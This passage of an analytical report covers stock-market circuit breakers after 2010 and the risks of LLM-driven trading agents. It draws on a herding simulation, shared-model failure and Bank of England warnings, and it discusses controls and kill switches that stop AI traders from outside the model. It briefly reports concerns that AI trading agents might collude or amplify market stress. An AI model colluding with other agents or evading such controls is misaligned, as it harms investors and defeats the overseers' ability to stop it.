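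The first of these findings is weaker than it looks, because three of the halts began within six minutes of the open, when prices are usually most erratic, and prices would probably have settled somewhat by 10:00 anyway. The working group was also partly judging its own members' rules, since it consisted of exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. A separate study by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, likewise found that prices steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts.

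More than 28 percent of stocks listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq also had at least one limit up-limit down pause that month, compared with 1.4 percent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. In the half-hour after the market-wide halts, prices rising to the upper band triggered more of these pauses than prices falling to the lower one.

CME staff still had to halt futures trading by hand. The exchange's computers did not receive the signal that halted share trading, so staff waited for word on a conference call and then stopped each contract, about a minute late. Some 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime.

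The newer thresholds would have mattered on 6 May 2010. The Dow was down 3.9 percent at 2:42 and 9.2 percent at 2:47. If the S&P 500 fell as far and at an even pace, it would have crossed 7 percent at about 2:45, close to the moment when CME's stop logic paused the E-mini. A halt until 3:00 would have come before the lowest trades in both Procter & Gamble and Accenture. It would also have delayed the buying that brought most prices back by 3:00, and the market would have reopened with an hour left to trade. In March 2020 sellers had an obvious reason to sell, which remained after a 15-minute halt. In 2010 many buyers had stepped back to check whether something had happened, and 15 minutes would have been ample time to rule that out.

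### January 2023: a fault at the exchange

On 24 January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in many of its stocks, which it blamed on a manual error involving its backup system. Share prices of some very large companies jumped or dropped within moments. Limit up-limit down pauses halted trading in more than 80 stocks, and the exchange cancelled trades in more than 250.

This case is the most like Knight's of all the later ones, as it involved a simple human mistake in a technical system and wild prices at the open. It also exposed a weakness in the bands, which take their first reference price from the listing exchange's opening. If that opening goes wrong, the bands may be set around a bad price. But the mistake lasted minutes, and no broker was building a position of billions of dollars. The exchange also had more freedom to cancel trades than when Knight asked for help in 2012,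 because the fault was its own.

### South Korea in 2026: halts during a long sell-off

South Korea has tested trading halts more often than any of these cases. On 29 July 2026 the Korea Exchange stopped share trading on its main market for 20 minutes after the KOSPI index fell more than 8 percent from the previous close. It was the exchange's eighth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors were selling semiconductor shares because they doubted that heavy spending on artificial intelligence would pay off.

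The exchange also has a milder safeguard, called a sidecar. If futures on the main index move by 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven program trades in that direction for five minutes. Ordinary investors can still trade shares, and futures trading continues. By late July the exchange had used sidecars 72 times that year across its two markets, according to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026). On both 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar, and a full halt followed.

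Those two days suggest that suspending program trades does little when people want to sell too. But they are not a fair sample, since most of the 72 sidecars cannot have led to any of the eight halts. However, some of those sidecars came as prices rose, and some of the smaller falls would have ended without a sidecar.

In 2010 CME stopped the futures and left share trading open, while a sidecar restricts some share orders and leaves the futures open. The causes of the falls differed even more. Korean investors had changed their minds about what chip companies were worth, and one economist told Lee that a correction after such a long rise was inevitable. No halt can reverse that kind of decline, so eight halts in seven months are not evidence that the five-second pause in the E-mini was useless.

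### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Critics in Seoul also told Lee that investors hurry to sell as prices approach a threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell 10,000 shares over the next ten minutes and sees the price within 1 percent of the level that triggers a halt. Waiting risks being unable to sell for a while, so the investor sells immediately. If enough people do the same, their selling pushes the price to the threshold and triggers the halt.

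Economic theory does not settle whether this outweighs the benefits. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that a halt rule could make a fall worse in this way. Albert Kyle had argued in 1988 that halts calm markets by giving traders time to take in news and find cash. Lawrence Harris suggested in 1998 that halts help if uninformed trading is driving the price and get in the way if real information is.

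Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, tested these ideas on all 1,513 pauses in Nasdaq stocks from June 2010 to June 2014. Of these, 400 were single-stock pauses and 1,113 came under limit up-limit down. Pauses rose from about 12 a month to about 74 under the newer rule, which fits its greater sensitivity to sudden moves. The effect of a pause is hard to separate from the effect of the price move that caused it, so Hautsch and Horvath compared the pauses with similar moves in the same stocks before June 2010, when no such rule existed.

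They found that when a pause rule was in force, more traders placed orders against the direction of the move, and they began to do so before the pause. Pauses tended to break the price trend, and the orders that arrived during them gave a good indication of where the price would settle. But prices swung more and trading volume rose before a pause, consistent with the magnet effect, and the swings continued for up to half an hour afterwards. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened. They judged that pauses protect traders willing to buy into a fall but do not cool the market.

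The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trades just before the March 2020 halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The two results can both be right, because Nasdaq stocks often had time to drift towards a threshold, while on 16 March 2020 the market reached it one second after the open, too soon for traders to rush to trade before the halt.

A race to sell also probably does not explain the last six points of the E-mini's plunge in 2010, which came entirely from stop-loss orders. Hautsch and Horvath also found that prices moved towards their new level early in a pause, and concluded that having a pause matters more than its length. This gives some support to CME by making it more believable that five seconds could have been enough, although all the pauses they studied lasted at least five minutes and applied to single stocks.

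Utpal Bhattacharya and Matthew Spiegel studied trading halts on the NYSE from 1974 to 1988. According to Hautsch and Horvath's summary, prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts that followed news, but to reverse after halts that followed an imbalance of orders. The Flash Crash was mainly a case of order imbalance, while the falls in March 2020 and in South Korea mainly followed news. When prices rebound after a pause, the pause may therefore look effective mostly because of the kind of fall it interrupted.

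### Price bands for overnight trading

The latest dispute is about overnight trading, when the fewest people trade. The SEC has allowed several US exchanges to open for up to 23 hours a day, five days a week, and the central data processors were preparing to start overnight service on 6 December 2026. The ordinary price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) added simpler bands for trading from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m.

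The overnight bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of at least a standard trading unit as of 7:45 p.m. The floor is 20 percent below the lower price, and the ceiling is 20 percent above the higher one. If a share closes at $41 and its last such sale as of 7:45 is at $40, it can trade between $32 and $49.20 overnight. The bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not cause a pause. The listing exchange may halt the stock, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the overnight session because the exchanges expect too few traders overnight for a reliable auction.

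Low-priced shares get much less protection. For a stock that closes at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from the reference price, so a $5 share could fall to $2. A $2.50 share has no floor, because its lower band would be below zero.

The exchanges expect that the bands will rarely matter. Private venues already trade US shares overnight with similar limits, and in data from one of them, Blue Ocean, only about one security a day came close to its band. But those data come from a small market and are weak evidence of what would happen on a night of serious panic.

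The main objection is that a fixed band can trap a price. If a company announces terrible news at 10:00 p.m. that halves the value of its shares, then until 4:00 a.m. nobody may sell below the band's floor and few will buy at that price. Traders Magazine's *SEC Announces Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading* (2026) announced in July that the SEC would hold a public discussion of the longer hours on 17 September. Clancy's *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (2026) reports that participants in the discussion warned that the limits could leave stocks at unrealistic prices. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), by the exchange operator MEMX, had suggested that moving reference prices, and perhaps pauses, might work better for a few heavily traded stocks. The exchanges plan to propose moving bands during 2027, once they have data from the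 first months.

Even the crude overnight floor would be enough to prevent an error like Accenture's one-cent trades. A fault like Knight's could still do great damage, because a router could buy without limit inside a band 20 percent wide, at an hour when fewer people might notice. The bands also do not cover the hours from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m., and Knight's systems sent the first e-mail about the fault at 8:01 a.m.

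## 2014 to 2026: how much the narrowness of the algorithms explains

Price bands, pauses and capital rules limit a trading program from outside. Another possible reason why neither episode became a wider crisis is that the programs involved could do so little in the first place. The word "narrow" covers three separate ideas here:

- limited scope, meaning that a program does one kind of task in one domain;
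- fixed rules, meaning that it follows the same instructions whatever happens;
- limited means, meaning that it controls little money and has little authority.

A trading program's code sets its scope and rules, but its means depend on what its owner, broker and exchange allow, and those limits can change without anyone editing the code.

### Limited scope

The large seller's program on 6 May 2010 sold one type of futures contract on one exchange and could not trade shares. But within half an hour some shares and funds had traded at a cent, because arbitrage programs and stop-loss orders spread the selling to the stock market. These also had a limited scope, but each responded to prices that the others moved, so their narrow tasks did not stop the fall from spreading.

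Scope mattered more at Knight. The broken function ran only on the 212 orders that carried the reused flag, and each led to an average of about $31 million of unwanted positions. At that average, a thousand such orders would have produced $31 billion of positions. The same 7 percent loss rate would then have meant a loss of about $2.2 billion, well above Knight's equity of $1.5 billion. This estimate is rough because a router can send only so many orders a second, but it suggests that Knight survived partly because the fault affected so few orders.

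Some of that protection was luck, since Knight had not designed the router to limit the effects of a fault. There were probably few flagged orders because 1 August was the first day of the New York Stock Exchange's program for small investors.

The router also could not do some things that a more general system might, such as borrow money, open an account elsewhere or interfere with the people trying to disconnect it. These limits help to explain why the orders ended once somebody cut the connection, but the preceding 45 minutes hardly tested them. The router did not need to borrow, because buyers had three business days to pay for shares, which in effect gave it billions of dollars of credit. There is also no sign that anyone tried to disconnect it and failed.

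### Fixed rules

The 2010 program based its selling on volume and ignored price, but a program can consider price and still be narrow. Suppose the seller had added one rule to stop selling if the E-mini fell 2 percent within five minutes. The E-mini was at 1,113 at 2:40, so a 2 percent fall would have taken it to about 1,091. The program would have stopped before 2:45:28, with more than half of its 75,000 contracts unsold.

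Knight's router had a similar gap, since it could not detect when customers' orders were complete. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Each program needed one more simple rule, which is much easier to add than general intelligence.

The one advantage of fixed rules was that they made programs predictable. A stop-loss order always does the same thing at its trigger price, so CME's computer could calculate which trades would come next and pause trading before they happened. The seller's program was also predictable. It waited during the five-second pause in the E-mini and then went on selling the E-mini, whereas a more adaptable program might have switched to the index fund SPY. The benefit was small on the day, since other traders could still sell SPY during the pause.

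The fast traders held very small positions, which protected them and the clearing house behind them but also meant that they soon had to sell what they bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers together held at most 6,000 contracts. A position of that size would have lost about $17 million as the E-mini fell from 1,113 to 1,056, a modest sum when divided among so many firms.

This limit probably had more to do with business than with software. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on theories in which such firms choose small positions because staying in a market all the time is costly and holding large positions is risky. In the economist Weill's theory, the firms' holdings stay level during a sudden drop, and they buy once the selling begins to ease. On 6 May the firms bought during the drop, so they used some of their small capacity before the worst of it. A human trader with the same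 limit would also have run out of capacity.

### Limited means

Both programs had the means to trade on a large scale. The 2010 program was authorized to sell $4.1 billion of futures. Knight's router built up positions worth more than four times Knight's equity. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it.

The 2010 program had a maximum total and stopped when it reached it. Knight's router should have been limited in the same way by the number of shares each customer ordered, but the counter that enforced this limit no longer worked. The table shows where each limit on the programs came from.

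| Limit | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 program could sell only E-minis | The program | Did not keep the fall out of shares |
| It stopped after 75,000 contracts | The seller's instruction | Ended the sale over five minutes after the E-mini's low |
| Fast traders held few contracts | Each firm's appetite for risk | Protected the firms but passed the selling on |
| Knight's fault affected only flagged orders | The router's code and the small number of such orders | Kept the fault to 154 stocks |
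| Knight's router could not resist disconnection | The program | Let people end the orders once they chose to |

The algorithms' limited scope probably reduced Knight's loss a great deal and may have saved the firm from immediate failure, but it did little to contain the Flash Crash. The algorithms' fixed rules made both episodes worse.

### Bostrom's reading of the crash

Writers on AI have mostly drawn other lessons from the 2010 crash. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. He described essentially all AI systems then in use as narrow. He called the crash a digression because he considered the programs not very intelligent and the threat they posed fundamentally different from his subject.

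Bostrom still thought the episode showed that simple programs can interact to produce complicated and unexpected effects. Competent people can base a program's instructions on a normally sound assumption, such as that high trading volume means a market can absorb a large sale, and the program will keep following them after the assumption has failed. He also thought automation helped end the crash, because CME's designers had foreseen that a market could move too fast for people to respond and had installed an automatic safeguard.

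None of this suggests that the algorithms' narrowness contained the crash. The point about rigid instructions is evidence against that explanation, and the safeguard Bostrom praised was outside the trading programs.

His account follows the regulators' story closely, and later research has weakened parts of it. He wrote that high-frequency traders began to withdraw as prices fell, while Kirilenko and colleagues found that the busiest of them traded much as usual. Economists still dispute whether the pause caused the recovery. But he was right about speed. The E-mini fell its last six points in five milliseconds, too fast for anyone to decide to halt trading.

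Knight's failure is better evidence for his point about safeguards. Without one, Knight relied on people to supervise the router as it ran, and the orders continued for about 45 minutes.

### When narrow programs act together

Some people who want to restrict general-purpose AI would still permit narrow systems because they think a program confined to one task can do little harm outside it. Knight's router gives this view some support, since its fault affected only one kind of order. But a narrow program can do a lot of harm inside its domain, and many narrow programs together may have effects that none could have alone.

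Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop the second point in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited AI agents, programs that can take actions as well as answer questions. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them by running code, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. Together they can produce a financial analysis that no single agent could. The paper cites an earlier model by Eric Drexler in which very advanced abilities come from many services, each limited to its own task.

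The Flash Crash only partly resembles this picture. The programs of 2010 also produced a result together that none could have produced alone, but they did so by accident, and they affected one another through prices rather than by dividing up work or exchanging messages. The crash is evidence that limits on individual programs do not limit the group, but it doesn't show that a group of narrow programs can become generally intelligent.

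Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection to reduce the danger. They would separate markets for AI agents from real financial systems, have people check outputs such as financial transactions before they take effect, and copy the circuit breakers that exchanges use. They expect no single layer to be enough and rely on different layers failing for different reasons.

That last condition did not hold in 2010, when many trading firms' own pauses took effect at once and removed the buyers. People would also struggle to check a program as fast as Knight's router. A circuit breaker can react fast enough, but it has to monitor the right measure, which in Knight's case was the firm's total position, not the main index.

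Min and Borch, who study risk in organizations that depend on complex technology, regard crashes caused by interacting algorithms as a new type of systemic risk, because smaller ones have kept happening since 2010. The claim is reasonable if "systemic" means that the danger comes from how programs interact, but overstated if it means that losses have spread from firm to firm, since they didn't after either the Flash Crash or Knight's failure.

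Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, similarly argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the programs are than on how people connect and govern them. The paper lists features that would matter, including how much the programs differ from one another, how directly their decisions turn into trades, and how well supervisors can see what they do. By these measures, the 2010 market was fragile although its programs were simple. Gong's argument is mainly conceptual, and the paper does not claim to have validated its market model.

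### A 2010-sized crash with AI traders

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, September 2026) used a simulation to test what might happen in a crash like that of 2010 if the traders were run by large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Each trader could only buy, sell or hold one stock, and started with 300 shares worth about $30,000. Its options and resources were therefore very limited, but its decisions came from an LLM's reading of the market instead of a rule that a programmer had written.

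Wang and Saxena first measured how three LLMs behave. They showed each model 108 market situations, three times each. The situations varied in recent price changes and in whether the position had just been bought or was already down 3 percent. Given only prices, OpenAI's Luna never traded. DeepSeek's model sold in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall if its position was already losing money. Google's Gemini often bought shares that had just fallen, but sometimes sold once its position was losing money.

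The simulated traders then made decisions with the same probabilities in an artificial market. It had one stock, with a true value of $100, and ran for an hour in one-second steps. Net selling pushed the price down, and more sharply when the price had recently been unstable. Other participants, called value traders, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

In the simulation of the 2010 crash, a seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The value traders buy at that pace once the price has fallen by 733 ÷ 80, or $9.17, so without AI traders the price fell 9.2 percent. Wang and Saxena then added 400 AI traders, who each made a decision every four minutes, and ran most versions 50 times. The table gives the average deepest fall.

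| Simulated market | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No AI traders | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna traders | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini traders | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek traders | 17.3% |
| The three models mixed | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek, each deciding every one to ten minutes | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek, with an exchange pause | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek, with an automatic freeze or loss limits | 9.2% |

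The 400 traders together held 120,000 shares, little more than half of what the large seller sold. The DeepSeek traders nearly doubled the fall because many of them sold everything at about the same time. Each account was too small to trigger an ordinary limit on a customer's trading, so the traders' limited means did not contain their combined effect.

These traders adapted to events but were no safer than a program with fixed rules. Unlike the 2010 program, the DeepSeek traders took account of price, but they reacted to a fall by selling. Faster decisions made things worse, since more traders could sell before the value traders had caught up. Variety helped, whether from mixing the models or staggering their decisions.

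The exchange pause, a simplified version of limit up-limit down, removed a little over half of the extra fall in the 2010-sized crash. In a separate test with no large seller in the market, a false headline led the traders to sell. With 400 traders, the price dropped by almost 10 percent, but the exchange pause never began in 300 runs with 200 or 400 traders. The sales arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price.

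Two controls outside the models worked better. One froze the AI traders' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for an LLM to respond. The other capped each position and stopped any trader that had lost 3 percent from trading again. Either control alone removed the traders' effect on the 2010-sized crash. After the false headline, the freeze cut the fall to about 1 percent, while the position and loss limits alone still let 6 percent of runs drop by at least 5 percent. The 9.2 percent fall caused by the original seller remained in every case, because the controls applied only to the AI traders.

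The effect of a loss limit depended heavily on its design. Wang and Saxena also tried one that sold a trader's shares at a 3 percent loss instead of stopping the trader. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more traders past their limit. Stop-loss orders in the E-mini had started the same kind of chain reaction in 2010.

In a calm hour, the freeze needlessly halted the DeepSeek traders 0.6 times on average and the Gemini traders 2.4 times.

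These results depend heavily on the design of the artificial market. Halving the value traders' appetite doubles the crash to 18.4 percent, even without AI traders. The value traders also never leave, so the price always recovers, whereas in 2010 many buyers withdrew. The market has only one stock, so arbitrage cannot carry a fall elsewhere. It also has no brokers or clearing house that could fail, so the model can test how deep a crash might go but not whether losses would spread. The results are reasonable evidence that similar AI traders could deepen a crash in a thin market, but they cannot show how large a real crash would likely be.

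Such traders are already in use. Wang and Saxena cite the broker Robinhood's report that more than 150,000 accounts had AI agents by September 2026. They also reviewed 15 academic designs for AI traders and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for an LLM. Seven of the designs had released code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research prototypes that could not send real orders, so anyone who connected one to a brokerage account would have to add the limits.

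### Shared models and the limits of circuit breakers

Mixing the three models reduced the damage because they did not all sell in the same situations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) discusses the opposite case, in which many firms' agents depend on one model. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the views in the paper are their own.

Suppose that 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of making a bad sale on a given day. If their errors are independent, an average of one agent makes a bad sale each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on a single day is less than one in ten million. If all the errors come from a fault in a shared model, no agent makes a bad sale on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 do on the other day. The average number of bad sales is the same, but only the shared fault can cause a crash. Adding more agents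 that use the same model does not reduce this risk.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence in advance. In their model, monitoring and circuit breakers cannot lower the chance of an irreversible disaster, because the model assumes that no review can catch the irreversible action in time. That assumption fits the events of 2010 and 2012 poorly, since the harm built up over many trades and a halt could prevent the later ones. Exchanges could also cancel trades, and Knight could sell its unwanted positions at a financial cost.

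### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has become more worried about AI traders since 2025. In October of that year, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was running scenarios and simulations to study whether AI agents might all trade in the same direction (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It was responding to an accusation by parliament's Treasury Committee that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

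Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, gave the clearest warning in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June. Breeden (2026) said that AI agents that respond alike to the same events could make prices swing more in a crisis. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) described the speech as a change of position after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

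Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

The concern grew in the autumn. On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that AI traders might collude, worsen price swings and threaten the supply of buy and sell orders. Two weeks later, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) described a new assessment by the Financial Policy Committee of what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. As in 2010, the worry is more about how programs act together than about what any one can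 do.

As a question for research, Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A market-wide stop would have been broader than necessary for Knight's fault, which one firm could have ended by disconnecting one router. It would also shut out the buyers who might end a fall in prices. A switch that stopped only the AI agents' orders would let those buyers keep trading, much as the freeze did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.
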